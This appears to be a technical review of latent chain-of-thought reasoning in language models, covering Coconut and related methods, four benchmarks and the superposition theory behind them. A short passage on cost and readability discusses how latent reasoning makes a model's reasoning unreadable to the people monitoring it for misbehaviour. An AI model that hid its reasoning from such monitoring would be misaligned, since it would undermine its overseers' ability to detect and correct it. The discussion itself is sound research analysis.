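# Benchmarks for latent reasoning: what GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, ProsQA and Blocksworld show about latent and written chain-of-thought

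## Latent steps, written reasoning and the baselines for comparing them

In latent reasoning, a language model carries out its intermediate steps as vectors (lists of numbers), without writing them as text. The usual alternative is explicit chain-of-thought (explicit CoT), in which the model writes out its steps before it answers.

Researchers judge latent models mainly by accuracy. They train one model to reason latently and another to write its steps, run both on the same test, and report the accuracy gap, which is the difference between their scores in percentage points. Four such tests are GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), ProsQA (synthetic logic) and Blocksworld (planning). Latent models score higher on some and lower on others, and researchers don't agree on why. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models, and much of it from the smallest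 version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents it. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 entries.

The embeddings of the text so far go into a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each position, drawing on the vectors at that position and at all earlier ones. These vectors are the hidden states. After K tokens there are K of them in every layer, as Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, spell out, and the model reads its next token off just one: the last vector in the last layer. Write e(x) for the embedding of token x and hₜ for this last hidden state at position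 t. Then:

hₜ = Transformer(e(x₁), …, e(xₜ))

P(xₜ₊₁) = softmax(W hₜ)

The matrix W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, looks up its embedding, appends it to the input and runs again.

Explicit CoT needs no extra mechanism, because the written text works as a scratchpad. Once the model has written "10×3=30", the 30 is part of the input for later sums. Writing out steps also makes the computation deeper, because a result from the final layer goes back into the first and passes through every layer again.

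The last hidden state holds 768 numbers, but the model feeds only the embedding of one chosen token back into the first layer. Later positions can still attend to the vectors that each layer computed earlier, so the rest of the information is not wholly lost.

### What Coconut changes

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the token out of this loop. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), changes only what goes back in:

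Written step: next input = e(xₜ₊₁), with xₜ₊₁ chosen from softmax(W hₜ)

Latent step: next input = hₜ

The swap works because hidden states and embeddings have the same length. One special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode and another switches it back. If the opening marker is at position i, then after three latent steps the input consists of e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂. Other names for a latent step are "continuous thought" and "latent token". Hao and colleagues fixed the number of latent steps in advance. They also tried using a small classifier to determine when to stop, and it did about as well.

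In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) gave a Coconut version of GPT-2 a GSM8K-style question that shows the difference between latent steps and written reasoning. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku. How long does she spend solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus?

In written mode, the model writes 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70 one token at a time, adding each token to its input before picking the next. It then gives the answer, 70.

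In latent mode, the model runs six latent steps and then writes 70. It produces no readable text in between, but researchers can apply W to each vector afterwards and see which tokens score highest. For the first vector, 3 and 10 rank near the top. For the second, 30 ranks first. For the fourth, 5 and 8 rank near the top. For the fifth, 40 ranks first, and for the state the model computes from the sixth, 70 does. This is a clear example, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that finding the right numbers in the vectors does not prove that the model uses them.

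### The curriculum

An ordinary pretrained model has never received its own last hidden states as input, and no dataset specifies what they should contain. Hao and colleagues therefore start from questions that come with a trace, meaning a written solution in steps, and replace the trace with latent steps a stage at a time. For Carmen's question the GSM8K schedule looks like this:

| Stage | What follows the question in training |
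|---|---|
| 0 | 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70, answer |
| 1 | 2 latent steps, 5×8=40, 30+40=70, answer |
| 2 | 4 latent steps, 30+40=70, answer |
| 3 | 6 latent steps, answer |
| 4 | 6 latent steps, answer |

The last stage removes all remaining written steps from traces longer than three steps and keeps the number of latent steps at six. It changes nothing for a three-step question.

Stage k generally replaces the first k written steps with k×c latent steps. Hao and colleagues set c to 2 for GSM8K. For ProsQA, where traces have at most six steps, they set c to 1 and use six stages after the initial one. On GSM8K, the model makes six passes over the training data in stage 0 and three in each later stage. On ProsQA, it makes five per stage. In both cases, it stays in the final stage until it has made 50 passes in total. Hao and colleagues reset the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters,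 at each change of stage. Adding three latent steps per stage (c = 3) made the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, spike and made results less stable.

The loss counts errors only in the text that remains after the latent steps. Training adjusts the latent steps indirectly, by passing those errors back through their vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective rewards vectors that help predict the rest of the solution, whether or not they resemble the written steps they replaced.

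The method makes training slower than training on written reasoning, which can process all positions of a trace at once. With n latent steps, the model needs n+1 forward passes in sequence, because it must compute each vector before it can compute the next.

### Other ways to train a model off written steps

Coconut took the idea of a staged schedule from iCoT, which Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They start with a model that writes full traces and delete the trace token by token from the front, fine-tuning throughout, until the model goes straight from question to answer. For 12×34, the trace is the two partial products, which take six tokens, and by the sixth stage none remain. iCoT puts nothing in place of the deleted text, so any reasoning has to happen inside the layers as the model produces the answer. It therefore has no latent steps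 in Coconut's sense, which makes it a useful comparison. Some surveys still group the two methods together. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), for example, count any multi-step reasoning that stays out of the output as implicit in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on two tasks together, without stages. As teacher, the model writes the trace and then the answer; as student, it runs six latent steps and then answers. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in every layer at the token just before the answer. A small two-layer network transforms each latent vector before it goes back into the model.

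Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that training sometimes collapsed when they gave Coconut more latent steps, and the latent vectors became nearly identical. To prevent this, they added a second decoder that receives the k-th latent vector, but nothing else from the question or the trace, and must generate the k-th written step from it. They discard this decoder after training, so it adds no computation when the model runs. SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classifies SIM-CoT as strongly supervised because every latent step has its own target, and Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised.

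In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) use a model that predicts one vector for each whole sentence of a reasoning trace. The vectors are either semantic embeddings, learned by training a model to reproduce the sentence itself, or contextual embeddings, learned by training it to produce the next sentence from the question and the steps so far. With either type, the model can run in two modes. In language-level inference, it decodes each predicted vector into a sentence and encodes that sentence again before predicting the next vector, while in latent-level inference it passes the vector straight on. Because both modes use the same parameters, comparing them isolates the effect of converting each step to text better than comparing two separately trained models can.

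Looped models also compute more without writing more, by applying the same layers repeatedly. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, apply a block of k layers L times, which gives the depth of a model with k×L layers and the parameter count of one with k. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes training a model on a range of loop counts so that users can choose how many loops to run. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Language*, call this vertical computation and Coconut's kind horizontal. Six latent steps in Coconut add six new vectors to the sequence for later positions to use, while six loops only update the vectors already there. The two are related (Saunshi and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought is itself a loop that produces one token per pass), but an accuracy result for one is only weak evidence about the other.

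### The baselines

Deng and colleagues observe that written steps show a model how to solve the problem during training and give it a scratchpad at test time. A latent model still learns from written steps during training but replaces the scratchpad with latent computation. The meaning of an accuracy gap between it and a baseline therefore depends on whether the baseline was trained on written steps and whether it writes them at test time.

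The explicit CoT baseline is the same base model as the latent one, trained on the same reasoning traces, but it writes out its steps at test time. The gap between their scores shows what the latent model gains or loses by not writing. The traces have to match because training the baseline on different ones, such as wordier solutions, could also change the gap.

The no-CoT baseline is trained only on questions and final answers, and it answers without latent or written reasoning steps. A latent-reasoning model that beats it shows that training on reasoning traces and using latent steps help in combination, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this confound as an objection to earlier comparisons.

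Pause tokens test the narrower possibility that extra computation helps even when it carries no content. Goyal and colleagues append copies of one dummy token to the question and ignore the model's output until the last copy. M pauses give the model M more vectors per layer but no new information. They widen the computation without deepening it, because the top layer's output is never fed back into the bottom layer. Hao and colleagues use as many pauses as Coconut has latent steps, and train on questions and answers only. Their version of the baseline is fairly weak because they fine-tune a GPT-2 pretrained without pauses, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that pauses help reliably only when the model is also pretrained with them.

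None of these three baselines combines training on traces with an immediate answer, and that is the combination that would isolate the latent steps. iCoT does, and Hao and colleagues also built stripped-down variants of Coconut for the purpose:

| Compared with | Traces in training | Before the answer at test time | What the latent model's gap reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | yes | written steps | leaving out the text |
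| No-CoT | no | nothing | traces and latent steps together |
| Pause tokens | no | blank tokens | traces, plus whatever latent steps add beyond blank positions |
| iCoT | yes | nothing | latent steps, plus differences in schedule |
| Coconut's curriculum without latent steps | yes | nothing | latent steps |
| Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens | yes | blank tokens | passing hidden states on |
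| Coconut without its curriculum | no | latent steps | the curriculum |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe train models that can each answer immediately, write out their steps or use latent steps, so the training data is the same for all three scores.

These stricter controls do not cover the four tests evenly. Hao and colleagues ran theirs on GSM8K, ProsQA and an easier logic test. The comparison by Hwang and colleagues also covers CommonsenseQA and Blocksworld, but its outside baselines are explicit CoT, no-CoT and Coconut, so on those two tests it cannot separate the benefit of latent steps from that of training on traces.

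### Cost, ability and readability

Latent reasoning could make models cheaper to run. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues timed GPT-2 at 0.26 seconds per question with written steps and 0.09 with latent ones. Latent steps may also make models more capable, since a vector can in principle hold several candidate next steps, while a written token commits the model to one. The drawback is that people can no longer read the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reasoning in human language lets people watch for an intent to misbehave, and that this opportunity may be fragile. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how one AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text, and reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. If latent steps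 matched written ones on accuracy, developers would have a financial reason to stop using written reasoning.

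## How the four benchmarks are built

A score of 50% means something different on each of the four benchmarks. On ProsQA, random guessing would get about 50%. On GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, 50% would be higher than every score that Hao and colleagues report for GPT-2. The benchmarks also differ in how many steps a solution takes, how exact each step has to be, and where the traces come from.

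### GSM8K and GSM8K-Aug

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a set of arithmetic word problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. The test set has 1,319 problems. In an example used by Hao and colleagues, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the solver must work out how much he pays per year.

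The trace has four steps:

4 − 2 = 2

2 / 0.5 = 4

12 / 4 = 3

100 × 3 = 300

The grass grows 2 inches between cuts, which takes 4 months, so John needs 3 cuts a year and pays $300. The trace doesn't label these numbers, so the solver has to know what each one stands for, and also keep its exact value until a later step uses it. Multiplying 2 by 0.5 in the second step, instead of dividing, gives one month between cuts, 12 cuts a year and a bill of $1,200. The solver also has to know that a year has 12 months, which the problem doesn't state.

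The answer is a single number and must match exactly, so blind guessing scores close to zero. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 got 1.4% of the test questions right without being trained for the task.

GSM8K's training set has fewer than 8,000 problems, so most work on latent reasoning instead trains on GSM8K-Aug, a synthetic set that Deng and colleagues generated by prompting GPT-4. The version that Hao and colleagues use has 385,620 problems for training and 500 for validation (choosing among saved versions of a model). They still test on the original 1,319 GSM8K problems, as do Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. These test problems are somewhat harder than the synthetic ones, at least by length. Hwang and colleagues count an average of 42 tokens and 3.6 steps in the training problems, and 57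 tokens and 4.3 steps in the test problems.

GSM8K-Aug reduces each trace to bare equations like those above, at about six tokens per step. A second version, GSM8K-Aug-NL, keeps the natural-language explanation around them. John's second step might read "The grass needs 2 / 0.5 = 4 months to grow back," which is longer but shows what the 4 means. Shen and colleagues trained CODI on both versions. With GSM8K-Aug-NL, a latent model has to replace more text per step and the explicit CoT baseline has to write more, so a gap between the two models measured on one version does not apply to the other.

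Most problems have more than one correct solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternative traces from MultiChain GSM8K-Aug, giving each problem between 1 and 10 valid traces, with a median of 5. This is still an undercount, because the alternatives always have as many steps as the original. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The standard trace adds Monic's 36 crabs to Bo's 40 and then adds Rani's 46. A Coconut model's vectors suggested that it added all three numbers in one step, which is equally correct but matched none of the listed traces.

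Some traces are also incomplete. In 125 of the 1,319 test problems, the last equation does not produce the correct answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe exclude these problems from experiments that need a full trace but include them when measuring accuracy. A few official answers are wrong, so even a perfect solver would score slightly below 100%.

Contamination may also inflate scores. GSM8K's problems and answers have been public since 2021, so they may be in the web text used to train later models such as Llama 3.2, released in 2024. GPT-2's original training data cannot include them because the model dates from 2019. When a latent model and its baseline start from the same Llama model, contamination could raise both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

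### CommonsenseQA

Alon Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that links everyday concepts by relations such as "used for" and "located at". They picked a concept and several others linked to it by the same relation. Crowd workers then wrote questions that mention the first concept and have only one of the others as the answer. Adding extra wrong options brought each question to five choices, so guessing scores 20%.

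In an example question from Hwang and colleagues, two people kiss goodbye without any worries because their relationship has a strong foundation of something, and the solver has to choose between "partner", "trust", "cooperation", "bricks" and "herpes". "Bricks" fits the literal meaning of "foundation", and "partner" and "cooperation" both go with relationships, but only "trust" explains the lack of worry. The solver has to compare the options with the whole sentence, using knowledge that the question does not supply, but doesn't have to carry an exact value from one step to the next.

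CommonsenseQA doesn't include reasoning traces, so Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rationale for each question. The rationales average 5.6 steps of about 11 tokens each. For the question about the kissing couple, GPT-4o first writes that trust is fundamental to a strong relationship and ends with the claim that a goodbye without worries indicates trust. The answer, "trust", is in the first sentence, whereas the answer to the GSM8K problem about John, $300, appears only in the last equation. This is one reason to doubt that CommonsenseQA questions take several steps to answer.

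The rationales also make results harder to compare across papers, because a different model or prompt would produce different rationales. Li, Bai and colleagues train on a set with rationales that Shen and colleagues released, and test on CommonsenseQA's official test set. Hwang and colleagues train on about 8,500 questions and test on 611 that they set aside from the official validation set.

That is a small training set for such varied language. Hwang and colleagues used about 100,000 documents of educational web text to train a model to reproduce similar sentences from a single vector.

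Some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer. The official answer to "Why would you take a bus to work?" is "commute", but the options also include "get somewhere" and "travel", which fit too. Another question is about what men's hair begins to do as they get older, causing a receding hairline. The official answer is "fall out", and "thin out" counts as wrong. On such questions the solver has to match the question writer's choice, and more reasoning may not help.

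### ProntoQA, the predecessor of ProsQA

ProsQA takes its invented vocabulary from ProntoQA, which Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. To make a ProntoQA question, a program generates an ontology (a small hierarchy of categories and their properties), picks a chain of deductions through it, and translates the result into English. Every question needs only one rule, modus ponens. For example, if Stella is a zumpus and every zumpus is a gorpus, then Stella is a gorpus. Real-world knowledge doesn't help, because the categories are invented.

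One question in Hao and colleagues has 25 statements followed by the claim that Stella is not floral, which the solver must judge true or false. The solution runs from zumpus to gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus, and every lorpus is floral, so the claim is false. The text also states that dumpuses are not floral, which is irrelevant to Stella but could mislead a solver that just looks for the word "floral". Saparov and He added distractor sentences to stop models from guessing the answer without reasoning.

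A coin toss scores 50%. Hao and colleagues use 9,000 questions for training, 200 for validation and 800 for testing.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that a solver can answer every ProntoQA question by counting, despite the distractors. Wherever the chain forks, the solver can move to the category that has more statements about it. In Stella's case, the text has three statements about zumpuses and two about brimpuses, the other category she belongs to. At each of the four later forks, it has three statements about the correct category and one about the wrong category. A model could learn this rule and score 100% without searching or doing any logic.

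### ProsQA

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA (Proof with Search Question-Answering) to require more search. In the question about Stella, every wrong branch ends almost immediately. ProsQA has longer branches that split and rejoin, and each question offers two concepts, only one of which applies to the person named.

Each question starts as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links that never form a loop. A link from terpus to brimpus stands for "Every terpus is a brimpus". The program builds the graph as follows:

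1. It starts with two unconnected nodes, X and Y. X will become the person in the question.
2. It adds new nodes one at a time. For each, it draws the number of incoming links at random from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5.
3. It chooses which existing nodes those links come from. With probability 0.35 it excludes all descendants of Y, with probability 0.35 it excludes all descendants of X, and otherwise any node may be chosen. A node at depth d has weight 1.5d + 1, so a node four links down is seven times as likely to be chosen as one at the top. This makes chains longer.
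4. It gives people's names to nodes without incoming links and invented nouns to the rest.
5. For the correct option, it takes an end node (one with no outgoing links) that descends from X but not from Y. For the wrong option, it takes an end node that descends from Y but not from X.

The resulting graphs average 23 nodes and 36 links. The shortest path from the person to the correct concept averages 3.8 links, and there are 1.6 such paths on average.

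Several of these choices are meant to prevent shortcuts. The program keeps two families of nodes similar in size, so the wrong option also sits at the end of a developed branch. It also puts the two options in random order, so a model can't infer the correct answer from its position.

In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, the question is "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" It comes after 23 statements about three people and 15 concepts, which makes it smaller than average. Starting from Tom and following every link gives:

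| Links from Tom | New concepts reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | terpus, dumpus |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus |

The trace gives the shortest proof that Tom is a lempus: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. A longer proof through gerpus is also valid. Tom can't be shown to be a scrompus, because only rorpuses are scrompuses and the links into rorpus lead back only to Alex and Davis.

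The solver has to track which concepts it has reached and which links it has yet to follow. A solver that follows one path at a time can easily go wrong. One of Tom's first two links, to dumpus, is a dead end. Terpus has four links, of which the one to lorpus is also a dead end and the one to fompus leads only to yerpus. The solver can also work backwards, which is easy here because lempus has only one incoming link.

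ProsQA has 17,886 training questions, 300 for validation and 500 for testing. Each answer is a short sentence, such as "Tom is a lempus." Choosing at random between the two concepts in the question gives 50% accuracy. A model that doesn't limit its answers to those two can score lower, and Aswal and colleagues measured 2.4% for GPT-2 without training on the task.

A model can answer a ProsQA question correctly without giving a valid proof. *Plan Canvas* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 652-million-parameter model that generates its whole output together instead of one token at a time. When the model wrote a full proof before answering, it got 91.0% of ProsQA questions right. On 12.2% of all questions, the answer was right but the proof was invalid or missing.

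The graphs also contain cues that Hao and colleagues' precautions did not remove. Cheng and Zhang (2026) found in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* that the correct concept tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. Where a person has several links to choose from, the one on the correct path tends to lead to a concept with fewer incoming links and more outgoing ones. Tom's question has only the second kind of cue, since lempus and scrompus each have one incoming link. Terpus has four outgoing links and dumpus has none, so a solver that preferred the concept with more outgoing links would get the first step right. Some trained models appear to use such cues.

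Two newer versions of the test address this problem. Cheng and Zhang built ProsQA-Ext, which has 400,000 training questions with proofs of 3 to 6 steps. The graphs in these questions resemble ProsQA's and inherit the cues. For test questions with proofs of 7 to 12 steps, they used a stricter method, in which each graph has two separate chains of equal length, one ending in the correct concept and the other in the wrong one. Any extra links point to nodes outside the chains, so each of the two concepts has exactly one incoming link.

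Niu and colleagues built Deep ProsQA, which also has two chains of equal length in every question, so a model cannot use length to identify the answer. It has 20,000 training questions, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with proofs of 4 to 12 steps. Their model scored 87.6% on ProsQA when it answered directly but 57.7% on Deep ProsQA. The missing cues may explain part of the drop, but the proofs are also longer, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

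### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a planning problem that AI researchers have used since the 1970s. A state describes where each block is, either on the table or on top of another block. A legal move takes a block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. The goal is a second arrangement of the same blocks.

Hwang and colleagues wrote their own program to generate problems with seven blocks. They use about 9,900 for training and 380 for testing, and keep the starting and goal states of the test problems out of the training set. The answer to each problem is the smallest number of moves that reaches the goal, and the trace lists those moves.

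A problem with three blocks shows why this takes planning. At the start, A is on the table, B is on A, and C is on B. The goal is to have A and B on the table and C on B.

| Move | Stacks afterwards, from the bottom up |
|---|---|
| Start | A-B-C |
| C to the table | A-B and C |
| B to the table | A, B and C |
| C onto B | A and B-C |

The answer is 3. C has to move off B before B can move to its new place, and then C has to move back onto B. Counting the blocks that are out of place would give 1, because C starts and finishes on B and only B has to end up somewhere new.

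The same thing happens in a seven-block example from Hwang and colleagues. From bottom to top, one stack starts as A-B-E-G-C and the other as F-D. In the goal, D is on B, C is on D, and G is on E, while A, B, E and F are on the table. In the trace, C, G, E and B move from the first stack to the table, then D goes onto B, C onto D and G back onto E. No plan is shorter than these seven moves, because C and G must each move twice. Other plans are equally short; for example, G can go back onto E as soon as E is on the table.

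The trace lists only the moves, not the arrangement of blocks after each one. "Move G from E to the table" is legal only if G is on E and C is no longer on G, so a model has to track these positions and update them after every move. One mistake can make the rest of the plan illegal. Exact positions therefore matter here much as exact numbers do in GSM8K, and the model has to track them for longer, because traces average about nine steps.

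However, the final answer is only a number, and the accuracy score does not depend on whether the plan is legal. Guessing is also easier than on GSM8K because the answer is never above 12. With seven blocks, at most six moves put every block on the table, and at most six more build any goal. Always giving the most common answer must therefore score at least about 8%, and probably a good deal more, because answers are likely to cluster around the middle of the range. Hwang and colleagues do not report how often each answer occurs, so an unknown part of their no-CoT baseline's 36.8% score may come from learning which numbers are common.

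### The four tests compared

Hwang and colleagues describe GSM8K and Blocksworld as lexically sparse, meaning that the benchmarks use few distinct words in fixed patterns, and they use this to explain some of their results. In GSM8K, only the traces fit this description, because the questions are in ordinary English. The table below gives average trace lengths over Hwang and colleagues' test questions and training sizes for the versions described above.

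| | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | ProsQA | Blocksworld (7 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training / test questions | 385,620 (GSM8K-Aug) / 1,319 | about 8,500 / 611 | 17,886 / 500 | about 9,900 / 380 |
| Answer | any number | one of five options | one of two concepts | number of moves |
| Vocabulary of traces | numbers and operators | open-ended English | invented nouns in fixed sentences | block letters in a fixed sentence |
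| Exactness of intermediate values | exact numbers | loose; many wordings will do | exact links between concepts | exact positions of blocks |
| Length of trace | 4.3 steps, about 26 tokens | 5.6 steps, about 60 tokens | 3.8 steps, about 36 tokens | 9.1 steps, about 73 tokens |
| Valid solution paths | usually several; median of 5 listed | no fixed set | 1.6 shortest paths on average, plus longer ones | often several of equal length |
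| Outside knowledge | a little, such as months in a year | essential | none | none |
| Score from guessing | near 0% | 20% | 50% | at least about 8%, probably higher |

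## The view that latent steps search several paths at once

Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's results on ProsQA to parallel search. A model that writes its reasoning has to choose one next step. If it writes "Tom is a dumpus", it has entered a dead end, and the traces it was trained on never backtrack. A vector can give some weight to both dumpus and terpus, so the model can delay the choice until later steps show where each leads. Researchers call such a mixture a superposition. Hao and colleagues liken the process to breadth-first search, which explores everything one link from the start of a graph before moving on to everything two links away.

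On this view, latent steps should help most on tasks with many plausible wrong paths, which ProsQA includes by design. They should help less on GSM8K, where a problem's wording suggests what to compute and so usually leaves less to search. They should help more on Blocksworld, since seven blocks standing separately on the table allow 42 different moves.

### The evidence from ProsQA

With GPT-2, Coconut answers 97.0% of ProsQA questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for explicit CoT and 76.7% for no-CoT. Writing out the steps therefore improves accuracy by less than one point over answering directly, while Coconut improves it by about 20. The gap between Coconut and explicit CoT is far larger than the variation between training runs, although explicit CoT does better in some larger models.

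Hao and colleagues sorted the written traces by type of error. Some contain an invented edge, a rule that the question does not state. Others follow real edges but end at the wrong target, a concept the question did not ask about. A model that chooses a wrong edge early and can't backtrack would make both kinds of error.

They then made one trained Coconut model run between zero and six latent steps and write out the rest of the proof. With more latent steps, accuracy rose and both kinds of error became rarer. The model's parameters stayed the same, so differences in training can't explain the rise in accuracy. The drop in path errors is less informative, because a model that writes less of the path has fewer chances to make a visible mistake.

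One test question is about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. The explicit CoT model reached a dead end and invented the rule "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut with one latent step wrote a valid path to the wrong concept, and with two latent steps it reached the right concept.

To see what the latent steps contained, Hao and colleagues switched the model back to text after each one and measured the probability of each concept coming next. A name like "lempus" takes several tokens, so they multiplied the tokens' probabilities. After one latent step, lempus was the most probable concept, at 0.33. After two, it was rorpus, a child of grimpus, at 0.87. A model that had written "lempus" after the first step would have had to continue from there. They conclude that Coconut had kept the grimpus branch open.

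This example is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. Any language model gives some probability to several next words, even when it then writes only the most likely one. Evidence of a search over several paths would have to show that the next step uses the alternatives. The second latent step can attend to the whole question as well as to the first vector, so the model may have found rorpus from the question alone. Removing grimpus from the first vector and checking whether rorpus then loses its probability would separate the two explanations.

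The same pattern appears across the test set. After the first latent step, the second and third most likely concepts hold a noticeable share of the probability. After the second step, their share shrinks as the model narrows its choice.

Hao and colleagues also suggest that waiting helps because it lets the model choose nearer the end of a branch, where the choice is easier. They measured each concept's distance from the end of its branch and found that the model gives clearly higher probabilities to correct concepts than to incorrect ones when the end is close, but the difference is less clear further away. In Tom's question, a solver can reject dumpus immediately, but it has to look two links beyond terpus to find lempus.

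### A proof for graph reachability

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea in *Reasoning by Superposition*. Their task is a version of ProsQA that replaces the English text with a directed graph. The model is given a starting node and two candidate nodes, and must decide which candidate can be reached from the start. They prove that a transformer with only two layers can solve this task if the number of latent steps exceeds the graph's diameter D, the longest distance between any two connected nodes.

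In their construction, the vector after c latent steps is an equal mixture of every node within c links of the start. Write V_c for that set of nodes, |V_c| for its size and u_v for the embedding of node v. Then:

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (sum of u_v over all v in V_c)

For the question about Tom, the vectors would be:

| Latent steps | Nodes in the mixture | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1 |
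| 1 | Tom, terpus, dumpus | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | the above, plus fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus | 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 |
| 3 | the above, plus yerpus and lempus | 1/√9 ≈ 0.33 |

After three steps lempus has a weight of 0.33 and scrompus has none, so the model answers "lempus".

Each latent step works as follows:

1. The first layer copies the two ends of every link to the marker that follows that link in the input.
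2. The second layer compares the current vector with the start of every link. Where the start is already in the mixture, the layer adds the node at the other end.
3. A final operation deletes nodes with very small weights, which are noise, and makes the remaining weights equal.

Because the second layer handles all links together, one latent step covers a whole level of the graph, however many branches it has.

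The best method known for written reasoning takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues do not prove that written reasoning needs that many steps, and they list such a proof as future work.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, in the worst case, written reasoning about reachability needs a number of steps proportional to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of nodes. This is roughly the length of the list of links, and it is also enough to solve the problem. But their proof is for an idealised transformer in which each attention head reads from exactly one position. The construction by Zhu and colleagues relies on attention spread over many links, so the two results together do not prove that latent steps are more efficient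 in the same model.

The theorem also makes the generous assumptions that each node has its own token and that all token embeddings are at right angles to one another. The second assumption requires embeddings with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768-dimensional embeddings, so its embeddings can at best be nearly at right angles. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

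Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions with proofs of three or four steps. With latent steps it was almost always right, while the same model with written steps or none scored about 75%. At the first latent step, links that start from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for all other links. By the fourth step, links on the correct path scored 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable links as a whole. The trained model thus gives more attention to promising branches, while the construction treats all branches equally.

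That preference might reflect the training traces, which show only the correct path. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained another version to predict a randomly chosen node at the right distance from the start. It was also almost always right, and its vectors favoured nodes similar to those the first version's favoured. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses training in a simplified two-layer model. It attributes the mixture to a limit on how strongly the model learns to favour any one link, so several paths keep similar weight while the answer is uncertain.

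These results come from small models trained only for this task. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found signs of superposition in models trained from scratch but not in a fine-tuned GPT-2, the kind of model that scored 97.0%.

### Which problems favour latent steps, and which favour writing

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extend the argument beyond graph search. They describe a problem as a network of small calculations, each of which may need the results of others. Written reasoning can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the number of calculations. Latent reasoning needs only a number of steps proportional to the network's depth, which is the length of the longest chain in which each calculation needs the result of the one before.

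Carmen's puzzle question takes three calculations, but two of them, 10×3 and 5×8, do not depend on each other. A latent model could do both at once and add the results in a second step. John's lawn problem takes four calculations, and each needs the result of the one before, so working in parallel would not help. Trained models do not always work in parallel even when they could. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave Coconut Carmen's question, 30 appeared in its vectors well before 40, as if the model had done the multiplications in order.

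Xu and Sato then compare what each method can do with the same limited number of steps. They use a standard scale of parallel difficulty. For inputs of size n, TCᵏ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of depth about (log n)ᵏ whose number of logic gates grows no faster than a power of n. With about (log n)ᵏ steps, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while written reasoning can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Latent reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful with that many steps if the two classes differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

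The assumptions here also favour latent steps. They allow the model's vectors to grow with the size of the problem, whereas GPT-2's vectors have a fixed length. They also allow a different model for each input size, and the comparison is based on the number of steps rather than total computation.

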